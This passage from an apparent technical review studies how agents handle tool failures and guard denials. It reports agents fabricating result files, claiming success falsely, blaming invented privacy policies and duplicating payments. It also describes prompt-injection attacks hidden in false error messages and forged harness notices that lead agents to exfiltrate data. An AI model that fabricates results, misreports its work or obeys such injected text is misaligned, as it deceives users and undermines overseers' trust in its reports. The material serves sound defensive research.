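C0 is what the agent gets if nobody intervenes. C3 and C4 differ only in whether the failed exchange remains, so comparing them isolates the effect of deleting it. C1 and C3 differ in position, but the note in C3 also restates the call and the error. The tools stay available in all five forms, so an agent that ignores the guidance can call them again.

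### An instruction that stopped nothing

The first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking, and six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Woo and colleagues ran the models deterministically, so the same conversation always produced the same reply, and any difference in replies between two forms was due to the form.

After a refusal, five of the six models always stopped in C0, without any help. Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 2% of cases in C0, in 10% when the guidance was in the tool result, and never in C2. When the researchers let the C2 conversations continue, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the same tool until the turn limit in 55 of 60 conversations.

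They then tried to strengthen the note by putting it in a system message, having the user write the same text, and adding "Do not call any tool again." With the failed exchange removed, each version stopped the model in 0 of 60 cases. Changing the structure of the conversation worked much better. The model stopped in 41 of 60 cases after two of its own failed exchanges, in 58 after three, and in 59 after one failed exchange followed by a new user message.

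The new message alone didn't make the agent stop. In a second study, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases with C3, which contains the note and the failed call, and in none with C4, which contains only the note. The model may need its own failed call as evidence that it has already tried, although Woo and colleagues don't claim to have found the internal cause.

Llama-3.3-70B shows the risk to developers more clearly, because it handled refusals well without interference from the harness. It stopped in 95% of cases in C0, 2% in C2 and 100% in C3. A developer who deleted failed calls to shorten the history would have broken a working agent.

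### How far the effect depends on the model

The second study used 60 new scenarios and 13 models in two groups. Woo and colleagues pooled all three kinds of failure and compared the share of correct next actions in C3 and C2.

| C3 minus C2, in percentage points | Seven models, 3B to 35B | Six models, 27B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +3.9 | +5.3 |
| Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1 | −0.2 |
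| The Llama model left out | +27.8 | +32.8 |
| Range of the other models | −2.8 to +1.1 | −1.1 to 0 |

The pooled gain comes almost entirely from one model in each group. Even the Llama family isn't uniform, since Llama-3.2-3B remains in the second row. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3. Llama-3.1-8B also got worse at retrying after a temporary fault, which it did in 82% of cases with C3 and 100% with C2. C3 is a sensible default because it avoids the worst failure, but developers would have to test it on the model they use.

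Woo and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations from real work. They inserted failures at 30 points in recorded sessions of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, and tested one model from each group. C3 beat C0 by 34 percentage points with both models. It beat C2 by 4.4 points with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could easily be chance, and by 12.2 points with Qwen3.6-27B (p = 0.027). The 12.2-point lead was no longer significant when the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it added other calls to the correct one. The evidence for adding a note with guidance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for keeping the failed exchange.

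Very small models have trouble whether failed calls are kept in the history or deleted. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested a model with half a billion parameters on 24 simple tool tasks. When failed calls stayed in the history, 31% of the model's failures exactly repeated an earlier failed call. Deleting those calls raised the figure to 80%, because the model was given the same conversation that had produced the mistake and, without random sampling, wrote the same call again. An instruction not to repeat a failed call lowered the figure from 31% to 24%, a difference that may be due to chance.

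Yet keeping the failed call also did harm in six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. It multiplied the odds of each token of that call by about 2.8, mostly because small models copy text already in their context. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of this effect. When Woo and colleagues applied Gumaan's measure to their own larger models, a record of the failure made the failed call less likely on average, and more likely in only about 12% of cases. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to avoid C3 with tiny models, but a weak one with models of the size usually used as agents.

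### Inventing the data after a refusal

An agent that stops calling a forbidden tool can still mislead the user about what it found. Woo and colleagues searched 3,261 replies to refusals in the short scenarios for invented values and found only two, both meter readings in C0. The agent only had to answer a question in these scenarios, so admitting failure was easy.

A test with Qwen Code put more pressure on the agent. In each of six small projects, it had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check the file with automated tests. The service rejected every request and required an access token the agent didn't have, so the agent could write a result file only by making up data. Woo and colleagues ran each task once with Qwen3-8B and once with Qwen3-32B, with and without a layer that recognizes failures and adds the C3 note.

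| | Runs | Reported the refusal | Wrote a result file | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer off | 6 | 67% | 33% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, layer off | 6 | 50% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Both models, layer on | 12 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

These percentages come from very few runs. Without the layer, five of the 12 runs produced a fabricated file and five failed to report the refusal. If the note made no difference, all five changed reports would go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16 (p = 0.06 in a paired test). The test also covered only one agent and two models from the same family.

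The table overstates the quality of the reports without the layer, because a program identified reports by keywords. Woo and colleagues read all the final messages. Of the seven messages without the layer that the program counted as reports, one claimed that the tests had passed after the agent added an authorization header, one only listed possible causes, and two mentioned the error but left a fabricated file behind. All 12 messages with the layer reported the access error and claimed no success.

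The test can't show that the note's position made the difference, because the layer also told the agent to inform the user, and no run put that instruction in the tool result. A developer who can't add user messages could reasonably start by adding the instruction to the refusal.

### When guidance is wrong

A layer that receives only text must choose guidance by inferring what kind of failure occurred. Woo and colleagues' layer looks for standard phrases, treating "permission denied" as a refusal and "rate limit" as temporary. It gives no guidance in unclear cases, such as a missing file. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that breaks tools partway through a task, these rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of the visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. In every case of wrong guidance, the layer presented a permanent fault as temporary.

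With this coverage, the layer raised the pass rate on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for large ones. A harness that was always given the correct fault type raised it by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, respectively, even though it put the guidance in the tool result, which was usually the less effective position. The layer had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state after several rounds of requests.

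Missing guidance and wrong guidance lead to different errors. Without guidance, most models in the first study failed to retry after temporary faults, but they stopped correctly after refusals. Telling an agent that "retrying is expected to succeed" after a refusal gives it a reason to retry when it should stop. Woo and colleagues didn't test false guidance directly, but they found that correct stopping is easily disrupted. When they moved the error into a note and added no guidance, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 100% to 60%.

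A harness can make the opposite mistake with a guard's denials. If it uses a phrase rule that treats "permission denied" as a refusal, it would tell the agent that different arguments can't help. But a Claude Code agent may only have to write out the full path, and a LeanGuard agent may have to pick another payment method. The harness should get the kind of denial from the guard, which usually has this information already, instead of guessing it from the text.

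### Advice to retry a write

A retry can be unsafe even when the agent is correctly told that a fault is temporary, because a payment that timed out may have gone through. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled scenarios and advise limiting retry guidance to calls that are safe to repeat.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured the danger on simulated services such as billing and email, using a ledger that recorded everything that happened. The agents were told to do every action exactly once. The table shows the share of episodes in which the six strongest models still duplicated an action.

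| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents checked whether the action had gone through and found that it had. In the second, they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will also resend a late one, because it can't tell them apart until the late one arrives. In 123 episodes the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended with a duplicate.

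Agents usually asked a person about actions they could not check, and duplicated 13% of them, compared with about 30% of the non-repeatable actions they could look up. Being able to check can therefore make agents overconfident.

Automatic retries by the harness reduced the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the user would rarely find out about the duplicate from the agent.

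The reliable remedy for duplicates is an idempotency key, a label the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if the agent repeats it. When Li let every write operation accept such a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Unlike a timeout message, a message from a guard that blocks a call before it runs can confirm that nothing happened. If the agent is told "This payment was not sent", it can safely send the payment after Ana approves it. After a timeout, the accurate message is "This payment may have gone through", followed by an instruction to reuse the same key or ask Ana.

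### Blaming a policy for a broken tool

Agents can also report a refusal that never happened. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave agents 30 routine requests, such as looking up a user profile or an account balance, and 12 tools that failed silently. Each tool reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, a meaningless code or a record missing almost all its fields. Neither the system prompt nor the tool descriptions mentioned privacy or permissions.

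Four models produced 480 runs. Singh excluded 84 of them, mostly because a Llama model got stuck in a retry loop. A fifth model sorted the remaining replies into three groups.

| Reply | Neutral system prompt (396 runs) | With added safety wording (380 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted a technical failure | 43.2% | Not reported |
| Treated the empty result as real | 56.6% | Not reported |
| Blamed a policy or permission | 0.25% | 3.95% |

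The safety wording was an instruction to the agent to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorized information. When one agent was asked for a contract's termination clause, it replied that the clause was "not available due to privacy and data security concerns". Nine of the 15 such replies concerned medical records, and the rest involved other sensitive data, such as contracts and staff files, rather than stock levels or account balances.

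The increase is statistically significant, but Singh's figure of a 15.6-fold rise depends on a single reply under the neutral prompt. In that reply, the agent claimed that the task exceeded the limits of its functions, without mentioning a policy. The models were also old for 2026 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models), and newer ones may behave differently.

The 56.6% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as fabrication. That statement is a natural reading of a tool result that reports success and returns an empty list, and it is quite different from making up a sales file. The main fault lies with the tool for returning the same result for "no such user" and "the database is down".

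If a harness blocks calls silently, that empty result has a third possible meaning, and the user can't tell which one applies. If Ana is told that a file is off limits when the storage service has crashed, she may ask an administrator for access she already has, and nobody repairs the service. If the agent describes a real block as a glitch, she may keep telling it to try again. A block message should therefore name the guard and state that the call didn't run, while a fault message should state that the tool failed and that no rule was involved.

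Singh also proposes a check that flags an agent's reply if the tool returned nothing usable and the reply contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". It raised no false alarms under the neutral prompt, where agents hardly used such words, and it missed the one reply it should have caught. A harness that logs its own denials could check more strictly by flagging any reply that mentions a refusal when it has logged no denial.

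### Notes on results that look normal

If a tool returns a wrong price in the right format, there is no error for the harness to explain. *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that checks for such results after a call has run. It learns from ordinary runs what each tool normally returns, for example that a price is always positive or that a temperature is a number. When a result breaks one of these patterns, the program attaches a note, which the agent may ignore, listing the suspicious field, the expected value and other tools that could supply the information.

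On difficult ToolMaze tasks with hidden faults, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% (35 of 320) to 28.1% (90 of 320) across four models. The agent succeeded only with the note in 62 cases and only without it in seven. After a note, agents switched to one of the listed tools about half the time and called the same tool again 14% of the time.

In further tests, the note was a general caution attached to every tool result. Agents completed 43 of 114 tasks when the note included the list of tools, 30 when it did not, and 29 when there was no note. In a separate comparison, replacing the details of the fault with a general caution made no detectable difference, although the test could reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more. As in Xu and Wu's experiment, the useful part of the note was an action the agent could take.

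The notes help mainly when the fault would otherwise stop the task. On a set of everyday app tasks that most agents finished despite the fault, 25 of 32 succeeded with or without the notes. On 114 ToolMaze runs without a fault, false alarms accompanied five extra successes and five extra failures. The program also misses many faults it wasn't built to find. It detected about 46% of faults modeled on real incidents, and only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text. All these faults corrupted information that the agent read, so the results don't show whether a note helps after an agent has sent or deleted something.

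### Runtime text in the user's name

C3 puts the harness's words in a user message, although the user didn't write them. Developers train models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results, so a note in a user message carries the user's authority. Woo and colleagues' note also repeats the tool's error text. If an outsider controls that text, the harness moves it from a tool result, the least trusted position, to a more trusted one. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't test it.

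There is good evidence that where a text appears changes how models treat it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the same false statement in a model's own reasoning, a user message, a tool result and a system message. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, moving the statement out of the model's reasoning significantly raised the share of replies that openly corrected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The tasks were mathematics and logic puzzles, so the effect may differ in size for tool failures. Models adopted the false statement from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed this resistance. A runtime note that repeats an attacker's error text could act as a similar endorsement, and an attacker can also forge the note.

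The harness could avoid part of the problem with a shorter note made of fixed sentences, such as "The last call was refused. Tell the user." The note doesn't have to repeat the error because C3 keeps the failed result in the conversation. An attacker could influence which sentence the harness chose but couldn't add words to the note. Nobody has tested whether this version stops Llama-3.1-8B as well as the full note does.

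Notes in user messages can also confuse the record of what the user approved. Claude Code's classifier looks for consent in the user's messages, so if a harness stored its notes there, a note that named a deletion command might look like Ana's request for the deletion. Woo and colleagues' layer avoids this by adding the note only to the text the model reads for its next action, so the note never enters the harness's history.

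## Malicious instructions in error and denial messages

Error and denial messages can carry an attacker's instructions, and in experiments agents have often followed them. An attacker can plant the instructions by controlling a tool, a file name or a web page, without breaking into the guard or the harness. Researchers have tested false errors and forged notices on real models. The other three routes in the table are inferences from how guards and shared projects work.

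| Route | What the attacker controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False error | The tool that returns the message | Experiments on 2025 and 2026 models |
| Forged harness notice | Ordinary tool output, such as a web page | Experiments that mix such notices with other disguises |
| Quotation in a genuine denial | A file name, argument or page that the guard quotes | Inferred from the design |
| Shared project | The hook or rule file that supplies the message | Inferred from the design |
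| Relayed advice | Text that a guard model reads before it writes its advice | Inferred from the design |

### False errors in MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten models against 12 kinds of attack by malicious tools on MCP servers. In a false-error attack, the agent calls a tool for an ordinary purpose, such as looking up a medical paper. The tool returns a fake error message with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get the result. The instructions are unrelated to the paper. An agent that follows them will write the attacker's login key to a file, copy or change a stored phone number, stop a running program, or save a list of its tools.

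The message looks like a correctable denial because it gives a condition the agent must meet for the call to work. Meeting the condition doesn't help, since the tool always returns this error. Zhang and colleagues checked the files and running programs afterwards and counted an attack as successful only if the agent had carried it out.

The whole benchmark has about 2,000 cases. The published rates for false errors are consistent with 305 cases per model, or 290 for each of the two Qwen models. The table compares false errors, instructions planted in the tool's description (which the agent reads before it calls any tool), and a combination of the two.

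| Attack success (%) | Tool description | False error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 4.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama3.1 70B | 4.9 | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama3.3 70B | 0 | 27.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 | 66.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 19.0 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 64.9 | 95.4 |
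| GPT-5 | 48.9 | 1.3 | 49.2 |
| Average | 20.2 | 39.2 | 52.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed the false error in 85% of cases and GPT-5 in about four of 305. GPT-5 still followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions, so it wasn't resistant to injection in general. It seems to have treated tool results as less trustworthy than tool descriptions, even though the same attacker wrote both.

The two attacks succeeded more often together than either did alone, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they reinforce each other. But two independent attacks would also succeed more often together, because the agent has two chances to fail. If the attacks were independent, their combined success rates would average about 52%, almost exactly the average measured in the benchmark. The combination clearly exceeded the rate expected from independent attacks for only three models: Llama3.3 70B, Gemini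 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. With Qwen3 8B, adding the second injection cut attack success from 67% to 22%.

The agents in the false-error test also had no legitimate tool for the task. When they were given one with nearly the same name as the malicious tool, the attack success rate averaged 14.6%. Part of that drop is probably due to agents that chose the legitimate tool and so never received the error.

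A few months earlier, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had tested attacks planted in tool results on nine models of the GPT-4o generation. Attempts to extract the user's data succeeded 78% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Neither study put the same instruction in both an error and a successful result, so neither can show that the error format made agents more likely to follow the instruction.

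### The same instruction in an error and in a normal result

Patel and Pai (2026) made that comparison in *VATS* with four newer models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The attacker controls a code-search tool and tries to get the agent to email project data to an outside address. Patel and Pai suspect that an error message prompts the agent to focus on fixing the problem, which makes it less wary of instructions, but they acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

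On average, the models followed the instruction 16.7% of the time when it was in a successful search result and 50% of the time when it was in an error message, which Patel and Pai describe as a tripling. Each model received only three successful results and one error, so the rates correspond to two out of 12 and two out of four. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, following the instruction in two of the three successful results but not in the error.

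A program then varied the error's type, wording and structure, and kept the versions that worked best. After one round, it had found at least one version that worked on each model. The non-error results weren't tuned this way, so this doesn't show that errors are the more dangerous format. Across all versions of the error, GLM-5.1 complied with 67%, Qwen3-Coder with 65%, Gemini with 28% and GPT-5.5 with 23%. The search inflated these rates somewhat by building on versions that had already succeeded.

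One version of the error message was a forged denial, with a false claim that a compliance rule had blocked the search. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder followed the instruction in it. GPT-5.5 complied with nine versions in total, even though it flagged the instruction as suspicious in four of them.

The same messages failed against two finished products, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents identified the instructions as attempts to steal data. Patel and Pai credit the products' approval checks and project instruction files, as well as the agents' own search tools, which let them finish the task without the broken tool. The 2026 evidence therefore shows that current models can obey instructions in false error messages when they run in a bare loop, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a product with such safeguards and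 tools.

### Forged notices from the harness

An attacker who controls no tool can still write a web page or file that appears to contain a message from the harness. Genuine messages are easy to copy. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent gets a reminder when the same call keeps failing in the same way. The reminder is an ordinary sentence between two tags that label it as a system reminder, so anyone who knows the format can put a different sentence between the same tags.

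In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) call this structural spoofing because the text copies the format of a source with more authority. According to their summary of AI companies' documents, tool results have no authority, however official they look.

A model that applied this rule perfectly would ignore every forged notice in a web page. But it might also ignore part of a genuine denial, since most harnesses deliver denials as tool results too. For example, if a harness blocked a deletion, the model might believe that the deletion had failed but treat "do not delete this folder by any other command" as data rather than an instruction to follow.

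Automated attack systems already use such disguises. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes fake system prompts and requests framed as error recovery. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defense, tests a fake note, written as if by the software that coordinates the agent, saying that the software has worked out what the user really wants.

Chen and colleagues' system rewrites an injection after each failed attempt. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the benchmark's own injections. In Claude Code running MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model, it achieved five of nine attack goals. These results combine all disguises, so they don't show how well a forged notice works on its own.

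### Genuine denials that repeat an attacker's words

A guard can also deliver an attacker's text without any forgery. Suppose Ana's agent is cleaning up a folder of files that customers have uploaded, and the guard blocks one deletion. The customer chose the file's name and wrote its contents. A developer who wants to give the agent plenty of evidence might produce this message:

```text
Blocked: "uploads/[name chosen by the customer]" is a customer file.
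It begins: "[text written by the customer]".
Resolve this before you continue.
```

If the name or the text contains an instruction, the agent now reads it inside a message from the guard. The last line makes matters worse, because the agent could take "this" to mean whatever the customer's text demands. A safer version has no words from the customer:

```text
Denied by file-guard, rule KEEP-UPLOADS. The deletion did not run.
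The path in your call is a customer upload, and uploads must stay for 30 days.
Leave it in place, finish the rest of the cleanup and list it in your report.
Details for the user: log entry 4127.
```

The agent loses very little if the message uses "the path in your call" instead of repeating the path, because the agent wrote the path itself and can tell which file is meant. If a call has several paths, the guard can give the position of the blocked one.

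Leaving out a quotation is a bigger drawback when the guard has found something the agent doesn't know, such as where a link leads. But an attacker who can add a link to Ana's project can also choose the name of its destination. The guard's message could instead identify the destination as "the shared cache", using a label from the administrator's list. If the agent needs the exact path, it can look it up with a separate command, which returns the path as ordinary tool output that the guard doesn't appear to endorse.

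A shared project can supply the denial message. If the harness loads hooks from the project's folder, whoever wrote the hook also wrote the denial reason. The hook is a bigger problem than its message, because it is a program and can do damage on Ana's computer without persuading the agent of anything. In a rule file such as runok's, the messages and suggested commands are only text, but an attacker who can edit the file and can't run a program could still use them to steer the agent.

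Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through a guard model's advice. For example, an attacker could plant a comment recommending a harmful "repair" command in a script that Cursor's classifier reads. The classifier might block the script but repeat the recommendation in its explanation, so the agent would receive the attacker's suggestion as advice from the guard. TRIAD's template would increase the risk because it instructs the agent to treat the guard's analysis as authoritative. Claude Code is less exposed because its classifier doesn't receive tool results and usually returns only the name of a rule.

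### What each defense leaves open

Fixed templates stop an attacker from adding words to a genuine denial, and a rule identifier lets the user look up the policy. However, an attacker can copy the template, including the identifier, into a web page, so a familiar format doesn't prove that a message is genuine. Blanks in a template are also a risk unless they hold only trusted values. For example, MetaPermit's rules determine its feedback, but the message can include the rejected value, which an attacker may have written.

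A harness can ignore security rules set by the project. Anthropic's classifier ignores auto-mode rules in the two settings files inside a project's folder, because a repository or build step could otherwise add its own exceptions. An administrator can also set central deny rules that a project can't override. But the classifier does read the project's CLAUDE.md, which may come from the same repository, so malicious instructions in that file would reach both the agent and the classifier that checks it.

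The harness could help the agent recognize genuine notices by sending them through a channel that tools can't write to. MCP's error flag doesn't serve this purpose, because the server sets it and the server may be hostile. A separate message type would work better, as long as the harness also removed look-alike tags from tool output.

Even then, the marking helps only if the model follows it, and the evidence that models do is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested a related defense that puts special markers around tool output and adds a system prompt about priorities. With this defense, between 15% and 19% of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash still succeeded, depending on the attack method, compared with 33% to 48% without it. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study by Singh and Mittal in which the same prompt-based defense had opposite effects on different models. A developer would therefore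 have to test a marked channel on the model they use.

Filters for suspicious text catch some attacks but also flag legitimate messages. Patel and Pai recommend flagging command words in errors and having the agent ask the user before it does anything an error suggests. About a third of the error messages in Xu and Wu's survey contain a next step, so an agent that followed this advice would often interrupt its user. Deleting the next steps, as Xu and Wu's filter does, might remove a malicious instruction without interrupting the user. Zhang and colleagues tried a trained detector on all 12 of their attacks. It lowered the average attack success rate from about 40% to 29%, but also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%.

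The most dependable protection is a guard that checks every later call, regardless of what any message said. If a false error persuades Ana's agent to email her files to a stranger, the guard can still compare the email with what she asked for. Chen and colleagues' results support limiting actions over limiting text. Only 0.4% of attacks succeeded when a filter restricted the agent's tools, far fewer than when markers were placed around the tool output.

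Such a guard still misses some dangerous calls, and it can't help if the attacker only wants the agent to give up. A forged final denial could claim that Ana's task is forbidden, and if the agent believes it and stops, there is no later call to block. Patel and Pai found that Qwen3-Coder abandoned the user's task in 88% of their tests with error messages, including some in which it didn't do what the attacker wanted. Here too, the harness could check the agent's report against its own log of denials.

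### How much the agent should learn about the policy

A detailed reason can also show an attacker where the policy's limits are. If a denial reads "Transfers above $1,000 need approval", a hijacked agent can send $999 instead. But agents that haven't been hijacked recover less often after vague messages, as LeanGuard's agents did after bare denials.

Vague denial messages do little to hide a simple limit. Suppose the limit is one of 1,024 possible whole-dollar amounts. Each "allowed" or "denied" can halve the remaining range, so ten calls are enough to find the limit, even if the denials explain nothing. However, every allowed transfer during the search moves real money and may alert the user. Vague wording and caps on repeated denials give more protection to a complicated policy, because mapping it takes many more attempts.

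*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) argues that even a plain refusal helps an attacker who uses one model to write attempts and another to judge the replies. The judge can easily recognize a standard refusal, so the attacker discards failures automatically and checks only the rest by hand. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker's chance of success can approach certainty as the number of attempts grows.

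They propose to answer detected attacks with harmless replies that look like successes. Let η be the share of apparent successes that are real, and K the number the attacker has time to check. If there are at least K candidates, the chance of finding a real one is:

```text
P = 1 − (1 − η)^K
```

Suppose that ten of 1,000 attempts get past the guard and work. With plain refusals, a perfect judge discards the other 990, so η is 1 and the first check finds a working attack. If those 990 attempts get fake successes instead and the judge accepts half of them, the attacker has 505 candidates, of which ten are real. Checking ten candidates then finds a real one only about 18% of the time.

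In Soosahabi and Namsani's experiments, misleading replies nearly eliminated successful attacks by three automated systems. But those attacks were jailbreaks, in which someone tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and the attacker read every reply. An agent that reads a denial usually works for an honest user. If the guard blocked Alice's refund and falsely reported that the money had gone out, her agent would tell her the refund had been sent.

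The calculation also assumes that attackers can't easily verify their results, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases in which they can. For example, an attacker who tries to make an agent send them an email only has to check their inbox to see whether it worked.

An attacker who plants text in a web page may never see the denial unless the agent leaks it. But they can practice on their own copy of the product and use the feedback to improve the attack. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of an agent's behavior to refine malicious tool results. These attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6, the model used for practice, but 24.5% of the time on four other models without further refinement.

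The feedback an attacker uses doesn't have to include a denial reason. The attack system in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) saw only the target agent's final reply and whether each attempt had worked. After earlier practice runs, it succeeded in 42.9% of 21 test cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer can reduce the conflict by logging the detail and sending the agent only the useful part. In the blog post *Stop returning the same "blocked" error from your agent guardrail*, Jain, who maintains a firewall for agents, also suggests logging the real reason and warns that response times can reveal information too. Anthropic already divides the information this way. A hook can record the exact input of each denied action, while Claude usually gets only a rule's name.

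Hiding Anthropic's built-in rules would achieve little, because any user can print their full text with one command. An organization's own entries, such as the names of its production systems, are more worth protecting. The log also has to be stored where a coding agent can't read it through its shell.

The agent could receive this message about the transfer: "This transfer needs Alice's approval. Ask her to confirm the amount and the recipient." An honest agent can act on that immediately. The $1,000 limit goes into the log, where Alice or her bank can check whether the guard applied it correctly.
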